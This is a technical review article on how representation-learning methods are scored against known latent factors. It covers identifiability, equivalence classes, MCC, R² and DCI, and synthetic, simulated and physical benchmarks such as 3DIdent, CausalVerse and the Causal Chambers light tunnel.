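# Scoring learned representations against known factors: what MCC, R², DCI and related scores certify

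## What it means to recover known factors

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a more usable list of numbers. Often a few variables that nobody recorded determined what each image looks like. A long-standing aim of the field is to train a model whose output matches those variables one for one. Nobody can check whether a model has done this on natural data, so researchers generate artificial data from variables they choose, train a model on it, and compare the model's output with those variables.

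Researchers usually reduce the comparison between a learned representation and the known factors to a single number. Common choices are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the coefficient of determination (R²) and DCI, a family of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Researchers tend to read a value near 1 as evidence that the model found the true variables. Whether that is justified depends first on what counts as finding them.

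Researchers draw a vector of d *factors*, z = (z₁, …, z_d), from a distribution they have chosen. A *generator* g, such as a graphics program, turns the factors into an observation x = g(z). The *encoder* f, the network under test, maps the observation to m numbers, its *codes*, ẑ = f(x). In the unsupervised case, the encoder learns from x alone.

Images of one disc on a plain background might vary in three factors: horizontal position z₁, size z₂ and colour z₃. We measure each factor relative to its average, in units of its typical spread, so zero means average. An encoder is *disentangled* if each code depends on only one factor, for example the first on position, the second on size and the third on colour. If the first code rises both when the disc moves right and when it grows, it mixes two factors and the encoder is *entangled*.

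### Why the images alone do not settle the factors

A good learner cannot in general recover position, size and colour by itself, however many images it has. The relevant property is *identifiability*, which a statistical model has if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a Gaussian (bell-curve) number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a deviation of 4.

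The disc has the same problem. Let position and size be independent standard Gaussians, *independent* meaning that the value of one carries no information about the other. Now define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The first quantity, u₁, is large for big discs on the right, and the second, u₂, is large for big discs on the left. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change that distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator could take u, convert it back to z and draw the disc, and it would produce the same images equally often. The images therefore provide no basis for preferring position and size over u₁ and u₂. Statisticians have known this for decades as the rotation problem of factor analysis.

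If the generator is linear, so that each observed number is a weighted sum of the factors, the data determine the factors up to order and scale, provided the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) is based on this result. For example, a scatter plot of two independent uniform factors fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and a learner that looks for independence can reject them.

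With nonlinear generators this no longer helps, and independence stops being a useful guide to the true factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the standard counterexample to Darmois in 1952. Given two observed numbers x₁ and x₂, one keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile among all cases with the same x₁. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. This yields two independent components without any reference to the true factors. Because the data can first be transformed in any smooth invertible way, there are infinitely many such pairs.

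*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) also describes a second general construction, which uses maps that mix the factors but leave their joint distribution unchanged. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give an explicit recipe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. They convert each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, then convert back. If the two factors are position and size, both uniform between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation sends the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82). The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both position and size.

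Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that preserve the distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one. An encoder that is perfectly disentangled for z is therefore entangled for the new factors. Both sets of factors generate the same images, so even infinite data would not distinguish them, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses. The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and real data may have structure that happens to match a suitable model's built-in assumptions. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, random seeds and tuning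 seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true factors.

Every positive result therefore adds an assumption:

- **Time or context.** Hyvärinen and colleagues review results for factors that evolve over time, and for factors whose distribution shifts with an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time segment. Independence must then hold across time lags or within every segment, which gives many more constraints than a single pile of unordered images.
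- **Paired observations.** A second view of the same scene, in which only some factors have changed, shows which factors belong together.
- **A restricted generator.** Gresele and colleagues assume that the factors influence the observation in directions at right angles to one another, which rules out a large class of counterexamples.

These assumptions allow different degrees of recovery. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe theorems showing that temporal dependence allows each factor to be recovered up to an increasing or decreasing function. With shifting variance, the simplest models recover only the square of each factor, so positions equally far left and right of centre cannot be distinguished.

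### Equivalence classes

No theorem of this kind delivers the factors exactly, and hardly anyone wants it to. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the example of two models of a tabletop that store a red and a blue block in opposite slots. Their predictions and decisions can agree throughout, and a definition of recovery that told them apart would be too strict. So a claim of recovery comes with an *equivalence class*, the set of transformations of the factors that the claim treats as equally good. In the formulation of Joshi and colleagues, an encoder identifies the factors up to a class 𝒢 if

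f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in 𝒢.

Generating an observation from the factors and then encoding it has the same effect as applying one of the permitted transformations to the factors. Three classes of transformation cover most of the literature. In the table, there are as many codes as factors (m = d), and the example factors are position z₁ and size z₂.

| Class | Permitted h | Example of the two codes |
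|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | h(z) = PDz, where P reorders the entries and D multiplies each by a non-zero constant | (−3z₂, 0.5z₁) |
| A separate invertible function per factor | h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d))), where π is a reordering and each h_j is smooth and invertible | (exp(z₂), −tanh(z₁)) |
| Any invertible affine mix | h(z) = Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | (z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ − z₂) |

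The first class is the strictest and is contained in the other two. If factors and codes both have variance one, the rescaling reduces to a possible change of sign. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) cites a result that, in one causal setting, nothing stricter is attainable without further assumptions on the factors. The second class still has one factor per code but allows nonlinear rescaling. In its example, the first code grows exponentially with size. This class is the natural target for nonlinear problems because functions of single independent factors are also independent, so independence cannot rule them out.

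Under affine recovery, the codes keep all the information about the factors and a linear formula recovers it, but a single code need not correspond to any one factor. The condition number of A, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction, measures how sensitive the unmixing is to noise. A low value does not show that the codes are separate, because the 45-degree rotation of position and size has a condition number of exactly 1 and mixes the two equally. Joshi and colleagues use the condition number to grade the mixing, and mistakenly write that a value of 1 reduces affine recovery to the first class.

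A weaker kind of claim concerns groups of factors. In *block recovery* one divides the factors into blocks and asks only that each block of codes be an invertible function of one block of factors:

ẑ_B = Ψ(z_B′), with Ψ invertible.

Within a block, the learned codes can be any invertible function of the true factors. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as recovering modules instead of individual variables. If the disc can also move vertically, an encoder might return one code for colour alone and two codes that each mix horizontal and vertical position but together determine the disc's location.

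von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, show how such a guarantee arises. They consider pairs of images in which some factors, the *content*, stay fixed while others, the *style*, may change. If the pairs show the same disc in different colours, position and size are content. Under their conditions a learner recovers the content block up to an invertible map, even when the factors depend on one another. It gets no help in telling position from size, because no pair of images ever changed one without the other.

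The limiting case is one block that contains all the factors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, call recovery of this block subspace identifiability, and prove and test it separately from recovery of single factors. It is a meaningful result in their problem because the codes must exclude noise that depends on the factors. Without noise it can be trivial, since the encoder f(x) = x achieves it whenever g is invertible and x has as many entries as z.

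Which class is good enough depends on what one wants to do with the codes. An affine mix is good enough for training a linear classifier, because any weighted sum of the factors is also a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant. But recolouring the disc by changing one number requires a code for colour alone. Even with the strictest class, what is recovered depends on what varied in the data. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a method for language models with a guarantee up to reordering and rescaling. They point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, the recovered quantities will reflect neither one separately.

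### From the definition to a score

No trained encoder satisfies f(g(z)) = h(z) exactly. Li and colleagues define the error as the smallest gap between the codes and any permitted transformation of the factors, and one can think of the usual scores as cheaper stand-ins for that distance. The protocol hardly varies from paper to paper:

1. Choose a distribution for the factors and a generator, and produce observations.
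2. Train the encoder on the observations, with whatever extra information the theorem allows (time order, say, or paired views).
3. Take n samples, and compute a score from their factors and codes.
4. Read a high score as recovery up to the class in the theorem.

The scores use three quantities. The *correlation* of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 or −1 for an exact straight-line relation and 0 when there is no linear trend. A variable's variance is its mean squared deviation from its mean, and *variance explained* is the share of that variance removed by subtracting a prediction of the variable. *Entropy* measures how evenly a total is divided. For shares p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1, it equals −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one share is 1 and greatest when all are equal.

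The last step of the protocol is the weak one, because each score has its own built-in equivalence class. The codes u₁ and u₂, the diagonal mixtures of position and size, each have a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with each factor, so a score that pairs codes with factors by correlation comes out at 0.71. A linear regression recovers position exactly as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and recovers size exactly too, so the variance explained is 1. The 0.71 is therefore no sign of failure if the theorem guarantees affine recovery, and the perfect regression is no evidence for a claim that each code captures one factor. The mismatch can be worse for the squares from the models with shifting variance. A standard Gaussian factor has zero correlation with its square, so an encoder that achieves everything the theorem guarantees could score zero.

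Hyvärinen and colleagues note that identifiability is a property of the statistical model, not of any method of estimating it. A score, however, evaluates one trained encoder on one sample. A low score may mean that the benchmark violated an assumption of the theorem, that training stopped too early, or that the score was designed for a different identifiability class.

To interpret a reported score, we need to know which equivalence class it presupposes and what it assumes about the factors, the codes and the sample. Joshi and colleagues find that papers mostly don't state this. A score may assume that the factors are independent, although many theorems allow them to be correlated. It may assume one code per factor, although the encoder has hundreds of codes for a handful of factors. When such an assumption fails, the result can be a *false positive* (a high score without the claimed recovery)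 or a *false negative* (a low score despite it), and more data will not correct either. A separate problem, which does shrink as the sample grows, is that with few samples and many codes, some code will correlate well with any given factor by chance.

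## Choosing or building a benchmark with known factors

A benchmark fixes the list of factors, their distribution and the generator. These choices largely determine which theorems the benchmark can test and how high a score any encoder can reach. Researchers usually begin with lists of numbers, where they control everything. Rendered images, configurable simulations and physical equipment are closer to natural data but give researchers less control.

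### Numerical simulations

In the simplest benchmark, the factors and the observation are both short lists of numbers, and the generator is a neural network with random weights. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses ten factors and a network with three hidden layers. The network must be invertible, or two settings of the factors could produce the same observation and no encoder could tell them apart. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones by a fixed ratio. Dividing the negative outputs by that ratio undoes the shrinking. The researchers control the matrices' condition numbers to make sure the matrices are invertible too.

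Such a benchmark has no fixed size, since a computer can generate new samples as the encoder needs them. It also lets researchers break one assumption at a time. The encoder of Zimmermann and colleagues learns from pairs of observations whose factors lie close together, and their theorems assume that the factors are uniform and that the distance within a pair follows a particular distribution. They tested cases where each assumption held and cases where it failed. Violations barely reduced recovery up to an affine mix, but they did reduce recovery up to order and sign. R² fell sharply only when the factors varied less across the whole dataset than within a pair, so that a true pair looked like any two observations.

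They also scored two reference models, which many papers leave out. An "encoder" that returns the observation unchanged had an R² of 62 to 68%, depending on the distribution of the factors, so an R² of 65% on this benchmark is no evidence of learning. A network that saw the true factors during training reached 99.6 to 99.8%, and the contrastive encoder, which never saw them, reached 98.1 to 99.9%.

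Dependence between factors is just as easy to add. Von Kügelgen and colleagues draw five content factors from a correlated Gaussian distribution, then five style factors whose averages depend on the content. Their encoder recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.98 in every version. The encoder should discard style, but the R² for style rose from 0.07 to 0.80 as they added dependence, because content had become a good predictor of style.

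### Rendered image sets

Image datasets with known factors have shadows, perspective and objects that hide one another, unlike data generated by a random network. Papers often reuse the same few datasets.

| Image set | Factors, with the number of values | Images | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 | full grid |
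| 3D Shapes | colours of floor, wall and object (10 each), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 | full grid |
| Cars3D | car model (183), viewing direction (24), camera elevation (4) | 17,568 | full grid |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two joint angles of a robot arm (40 each) | 1,036,800 | full grid |
| 3DIdent | ten continuous factors: position (3), rotation (3), spotlight position, and the hues of object, spotlight and background | about 275,000 | independent random draws |
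| Causal3DIdent | the same ten, plus object class (7) | about 277,000 | random draws with dependent object factors |

MPI3D exists both as renderings and as photographs of a real robot arm. Zimmermann and colleagues introduced 3DIdent, whose only object is a teapot. von Kügelgen and colleagues added six more objects to make Causal3DIdent and let the object's factors depend on other factors. For instance, a hare's colour is centred on the colours of the background and the spotlight, as in camouflage.

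A *full grid* contains every combination of factor values exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 images in dSprites), so picking images from it uniformly at random makes the factors independent. Joshi and colleagues point out that all the standard benchmarks sample their factors independently. To test a method on dependent factors, researchers must discard part of the grid or weight its images unequally.

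Full grids also quickly become too large to render. Ten factors with ten values each would need ten billion images, so 3DIdent uses random draws instead. For methods that learn from pairs, this means that the second image required by the theory usually does not exist. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) describes the usual workaround on 3DIdent, which is to sample the second set of factors from the desired distribution and then use the rendered image whose factors are closest. With 275,000 images spread evenly over ten factors, even the closest image typically differs from the sample by a little under a tenth of the range in each factor. The encoder therefore trains on a somewhat different distribution of pairs from the one in the theorem.

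### Discrete, circular and symmetric factors

Some factors make a perfect score impossible, or make it depend on an arbitrary choice by the people who built the data.

*Discrete* factors often have no natural order. Suppose a data set numbers its shapes square = 1, ellipse = 2 and heart = 3, and an encoder's code is 1 for squares, 3 for ellipses and 2 for hearts. The code separates the three shapes perfectly, but with equal numbers of each its correlation with the label is only 0.5. Renumbering the shapes would raise it to 1. Cars3D has 183 car models, which can be numbered in far more ways. Discrete factors may also violate the assumptions of the theorem that a benchmark is meant to test. The results of von Kügelgen and colleagues require a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, which a factor with a few separate values does not have. A quantity that is continuous in the world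 can also be discrete in the data. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023), the object in the images has only three possible horizontal positions and three vertical ones.

*Circular* factors return to their starting point. Daunhawer and colleagues draw hues uniformly between 0 and 1, and both ends are the same red on the colour wheel. Any code from a continuous encoder must therefore return to its starting value as the hue runs from 0 to 1. A single code then takes the same value at different hues, although a very steep function can come close to a clean jump. Two codes can represent the hue without this ambiguity by giving the cosine and sine of its position on the wheel, but this encoding still scores below 1. For evenly spread hues, the sine has a correlation of about 0.78 in absolute value with the hue number, and the cosine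 has a correlation of zero. A linear regression on both explains only 61% of the variance, even though together they determine the hue exactly.

If a factor is *symmetric*, the image does not fully determine its value. A square looks the same after a quarter-turn, so its image is identical at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees. An ellipse repeats after half a turn, and a heart only after a full one. If a shape looks the same in k orientations, its image is consistent with k equally spaced angles. When the angle is uniform over the full turn, all k are equally likely and the best prediction is their average, which varies over a range only 1/k as wide as the full turn. The variance of a uniform variable grows with the square of its range, so a predictor can explain at most 1/k² of the variance in the angle. This limit is 1/16 for squares, 1/4 for ellipses and 1 for hearts. With equal numbers of the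 three shapes, the highest possible R² for rotation is about 0.44 for any encoder.

Training a network to predict the true factors and scoring it on new images can reveal such ceilings. The network will fail on the rotation of squares just as an unsupervised encoder does. This test won't reveal the numbering problem, though, because a supervised network learns whichever numbering the data set uses. Separate scores for each factor are more useful here than an average, because in an average one unreachable factor looks the same as a general weakness.

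### Configurable simulations and the list of factors

A fixed image set may not satisfy the assumptions of a new theorem. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers a simulator that users can reconfigure. It has 24 scenes in four domains: people in rooms, physical processes, robots at work and city traffic. The released data comprise about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The paper gives the number of video frames as 3 million in one place and 300 million in another; the lower number would mean about 21 frames per video. Each scene has 3 to 129 factors, some continuous, such as speed and mass, and some discrete, such as object type. Users can change the strength of gravity, the distance that drivers keep from the car in front, or the time between video frames, and can intervene on a chosen variable partway through a video.

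Chen and colleagues first sample some variables and then compute others from them. In the physical scenes the formulas are laws of nature. In the images of people, which have 19 controllable variables, the researchers invented the causal links to create useful dependencies and do not claim that they are realistic. One physical scene shows a cylinder resting on a spring, and has five factors: the cylinder's height h, radius r and mass m, the spring's stiffness k, and its compression l. The simulator sets

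m ∝ h·r² and l ∝ m/k,

so only three of the five can vary freely. A scene with a refracted light ray has three factors, of which two determine the third.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with an electrical resistor. Voltage, current and resistance are all measurable, but Ohm's law, V = IR, fixes any one of them given the other two. Adding temperature, which determines the resistance of a given material, makes four quantities with two degrees of freedom. A benchmark could list all four or just temperature and current, and nothing in the data favours either list. A learner that finds a code for voltage without built-in knowledge of Ohm's law has found something real. Similarly, in the spring example, an encoder that isolates height, radius and stiffness contains everything needed to compute mass and compression, but its MCC will be lower because it lacks separate codes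 for those two.

The right list of factors depends on what the representation is for. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers estimating the effect of a treatment while adjusting for several background variables. The codes may mix those variables in any invertible way, because the adjustment uses them only as a group. If the treatment or the outcome is itself hidden, the requirement is much stricter. Even a code that is an unknown nonlinear function of the outcome alone does not give the average effect without additional information.

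### CausalVerse with assumptions broken and met

Chen and colleagues trained four methods on three of the physical scenes without adapting the scenes to the methods. The four methods and a supervised reference model all used the same pretrained image network. The scores are averages over the three scenes.

| Method | Mismatch with the scenes | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | none | 0.99 | 0.99 |
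| Sufficient Change | too few domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | causal links not sparse | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Multiview | method targets blocks of factors | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive Learning | method targets blocks of factors | 0.43 | 0.97 |

The supervised scores rule out missing information in the images and too small a network as explanations for the low MCC values. But those values need to be interpreted differently for each method. Multiview and Contrastive Learning aim to recover blocks, so R² tests their claims, and they score well on it. Mechanism Sparsity, which relies on each factor influencing only a few others, scored poorly on both MCC and R². Sufficient Change aims to recover single factors, but it needs data from at least 2n + 1 domains, where n is the number of factors whose distribution changes from one domain to the next. The scenes provide four views, which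 would be enough for only one such factor.

To test the Sufficient Change assumption on its own, Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views. They report a clear rise in MCC but don't give its size in the text. The new version has 40,040 images and the original had about 40,000, so a larger sample doesn't explain the rise. Configurable benchmarks are most useful for results like this, which tie a failure to one particular assumption.

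On the images of people, Sufficient Change uses the room as its domain label. When Chen and colleagues broke the assumption further by giving the method incorrect labels, R² fell to −6.77, so the mean squared prediction error was nearly eight times the variance of the factors. On video, five methods designed for data that change over time reached an MCC of only 0.17 to 0.25 in two scenes, with an R² between 0.49 and 0.65.

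### A physical benchmark

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out natural noise such as sensor variability. Physical equipment supplies that noise and can still have known factors if a computer operates the controls. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two such devices, described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). One is a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, light sensors, and two polarising filters that motors can rotate. The tunnel measures 41 variables, and an experimenter can set 32 of them, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

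Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used five of the controls as factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. They chose the distribution of the factors to match each method's assumptions, which left the optics as the only part outside their control. The optics are simple. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters multiply it by a factor proportional to

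cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that always gets through.

This formula is symmetric, because the dimming depends only on the size of the difference between the angles and is the same for +10 and −10 degrees. But reflections from the frames of the filters form a halo at the edge of the picture, which reveals the individual angles. Gamella and colleagues trained a small supervised network to confirm that the images contain all five factors, and it reached an R² of 0.976 on one data set and 0.914 on the other. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel so that they could run each method on real and simulated versions of the same data.

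The three methods that they tested rely on different kinds of extra information:

- **Contrastive CRL** (causal representation learning) uses data from interventions that shift one factor at a time, and tries to recover both the factors and the causal links between them. It trained on 60,000 images.
- **Multiview CRL** uses several simultaneous measurements and tries to recover the block of factors that they share. The camera image depends on all five factors, a group of electrical and light sensors depends only on the lamp colours, and each filter has its own angle sensor.
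- **CITRIS** uses a time series, here with 100,000 steps, and a record of which factor the experimenter set at each step.

| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal links | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for a factor from its own codes | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a factor from another factor's codes | 0.620 | 0.636 |

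Contrastive CRL was the only method that worked in simulation but failed on the real tunnel. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image, whereas the real lamp flickers and the sensors add errors. That is plausible, but noise is not the only difference between the two versions, because their simulator also blurs the fine reflections from the filter frames. Tuning did not help, and no average score rose above 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings.

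Multiview CRL partly succeeded. It recovered the lamp colours from the images and the light sensors, with an R² of about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue in tuning runs at the learning rate and batch size of the main experiment. It should also have recovered each filter's angle from the images and that filter's angle sensor, but R² was only about 0.38 for both angles. This task looks easier because the sensor reading is almost exactly the angle itself. The sensor encoder had learned the angle but the image encoder had not, although the same image network reached 0.993 with supervision. Results were similar in the simulator, so noise cannot be the main cause.

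CITRIS also failed in both versions, and Gamella and colleagues could not establish why. They had left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true factors to select the best model during training, because nobody has the true factors in a real application. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they corrected the paper, chiefly to clarify that different settings of the controls do produce different images, which is necessary for any method to recover the settings from the images.

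### What success on synthetic data establishes

A good score on data built to satisfy a theorem's assumptions shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because such theorems typically assume unlimited data and perfect training. Multiview CRL and CITRIS show how much can go wrong with finite data and imperfect training, even on a noise-free simulator.

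Success does not show that the assumptions hold elsewhere. Gamella and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a new method is tested only on synthetic data from its developers, who can choose a generator that suits it. A stronger evaluation adds data designed by someone else and versions of the synthetic data that break the assumptions one at a time. The light tunnel has a milder version of this limitation. Its optics are real, but the experimenters invent the causal links between the controls, so it cannot test whether a method's assumptions about those links are realistic. Gamella and colleagues therefore treat only failure in the tunnel as truly informative, because a method that cannot handle five controls and a camera will probably struggle with anything more complex, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

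## The mean correlation coefficient: computing it and reading it

Once a benchmark has supplied factors and codes for the same observations, the most common next step is to compute the MCC by pairing each factor with a different code and averaging the absolute correlations within the pairs. A value of 1 is easy to interpret, but lower values are harder because mixing, nonlinearity, noise and missing factors can all produce the same number.

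### The algorithm

The calculation starts from n observations, each with its d factors and m codes. Here m = d.

1. Compute the correlation between every factor and every code across the n observations, and drop the signs. The result is a d by m matrix with entries C_ij = |corr(z_i, ẑ_j)|.
2. Find the one-to-one matching π of factors to codes that has the largest total correlation.
3. Divide that total by d.

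As a formula,

MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|.

The MCC is unaffected by exactly the differences that the strictest equivalence class permits, plus a constant shift. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) points out that correlation does not change when a code is shifted or multiplied by a positive number. Taking the absolute value makes the score independent of sign, and searching over matchings makes it independent of the order of the codes.

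The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the disc images vary in position, size and colour, all independent, and an imperfect encoder gives these absolute correlations:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Size | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

A *greedy* procedure takes the largest entry, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. It pairs colour with code 3 (0.90), then position with code 1 (0.70), which leaves size with code 2 (0.10), for an average of 0.57. The best matching keeps colour with code 3 but pairs position with code 2 (0.65) and size with code 1 (0.65). This raises the average to 0.73, because the correlation for position falls by only 0.05 while the one for size rises by 0.55.

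Averaging each factor's highest correlation without matching would give 0.75, but it would count code 1 twice. A single code that mixes several factors would then be credited for all of them.

With three factors there are only six matchings to compare, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *I Don't Need u* (2021) uses the standard solution, the Hungarian algorithm, which Kuhn published in 1955. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of factors. Software libraries often call this task the *linear sum assignment problem*. The routine in SciPy, a Python library, minimizes the total unless the user sets it to maximize.

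### From time-contrastive learning to a standard score

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. Time-contrastive learning (TCL) is a method for factors whose distribution changes over time. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment a data point came from. To do this, the network must learn how the factors' distributions differ between segments.

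In their simulation, 20 factors followed Laplace distributions, which are sharply peaked and symmetric around zero, and the spread of each factor changed from one segment of 512 points to the next. Here, TCL recovers the absolute values of the factors up to a linear mix, which a final round of linear ICA undoes. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore correlated their estimates with a function of the factors, in effect their absolute values. If they had used the factors themselves, a perfect result would have scored about zero, like a Gaussian factor compared with its square. They also took absolute values of the competing methods' outputs to keep the comparison fair. From the start, then, using the score meant comparing the codes with what the theorem guarantees, a step that later users can easily forget. They describe no matching algorithm, but for one competing method they kept the 20 components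 that correlated best with the factors.

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), published in 2020, linked this line of theory to a popular family of generative models. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) then used MCC to compare the method it introduced with iVAE and TCL on simulations with five factors. ICE-BeeM did about as well as the other two when the factors were independent within each segment, and better when they were dependent, especially with a four-layer generator.

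Khemakhem and colleagues also computed MCC between the codes of two training runs. They trained models from 20 random starting points on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for which nobody knows the true factors. A high MCC between runs shows that training reproduces the same codes, but not that the codes match any real factors, since two runs could produce the same mixture of position and size.

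Joshi and colleagues counted MCC in 25 of the 62 papers in their survey, and it was more common in work on nonlinear ICA (61%) than in work on causal representation learning (29%). Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, describe MCC as the common metric in ICA, while disentanglement researchers use a varied set that includes DCI. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders apply the same matching to the directions in two dictionaries instead of to codes and factors.

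### Pearson or Spearman correlation

The correlation used so far is *Pearson's*, which measures only linear relations. If a theorem guarantees recovery up to a separate invertible function per factor, an encoder can meet that guarantee fully and still score well below 1.

Suppose each factor z is a standard Gaussian and its code is z³. The averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, so

corr(z, z³) = 3/√(1 × 15) ≈ 0.775.

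The MCC is 0.775 even though cubing loses no information and mixes no factors. How far the score falls below 1 also depends on the distribution of the factor. If z is uniform between −1 and 1, the same code has a correlation of about 0.92, because a uniform variable has no extreme values for cubing to stretch.

*Spearman's* correlation replaces every value with its rank in the sample before computing Pearson's. An increasing function leaves the ranks unchanged and a decreasing function reverses them, so the cube scores exactly 1. The codes exp(z₂) and −tanh(z₁), from the earlier example of recovery up to a separate function per factor, also score 1. For Gaussian factors, the absolute Pearson correlations between these codes and their factors are 0.76 and 0.96, which average to 0.86.

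The choice between Pearson and Spearman MCC should depend on the claim being tested. Joshi and colleagues treat Pearson MCC as a test of whether the codes match the factors up to reordering and rescaling, and Spearman MCC as also suitable when the codes are nonlinear functions of single factors. A Spearman MCC of 1 cannot support the stricter claim, because the score is the same whether a code equals z or z³. Computing both takes very little time, and a Spearman value well above the Pearson value suggests that the codes are nonlinear functions of their factors.

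Neither version handles functions that both rise and fall. For example, a factor distributed symmetrically around zero has zero correlation with its square under both. Joshi and colleagues also evaluate a variant with the *randomised dependence coefficient*, which applies many random nonlinear functions to both variables and finds the combinations that correlate best. This coefficient is close to 1 for a factor and its square, even though squaring loses the factor's sign. A high value is therefore evidence that each code depends strongly on its factor, but weaker evidence that the factor can be recovered from the code.

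### Matching after a linear alignment

Khemakhem and colleagues call recovery up to order, scale and a constant shift *strong* identifiability, and recovery up to an affine map *weak* identifiability. Each has its own version of the score, and the one described so far is the *strong MCC*. To compute the *weak MCC*, the evaluator first fits a linear map that brings the codes as close as possible to the factors, then computes the MCC of the transformed codes.

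The usual tool for the fit is *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA). It finds the weighted sum of codes and the weighted sum of factors that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The codes u₁ and u₂, the diagonal mixtures of position and size, have a strong MCC of 0.71. Their weak MCC is 1 because the alignment rotates them back.

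A weak MCC of 1 therefore shows only that the factors were recovered up to an affine transformation, which is not enough for some uses. For example, Khemakhem and colleagues mention a method for inferring causes that tests whether recovered factors are independent of the observed variables, and they note that it would not work at all on factors recovered only up to a rotation. Papers that use both versions of MCC, such as *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022), label them. A reader who finds an unlabelled MCC should check whether the recovered factors were aligned with the true ones before the score was computed.

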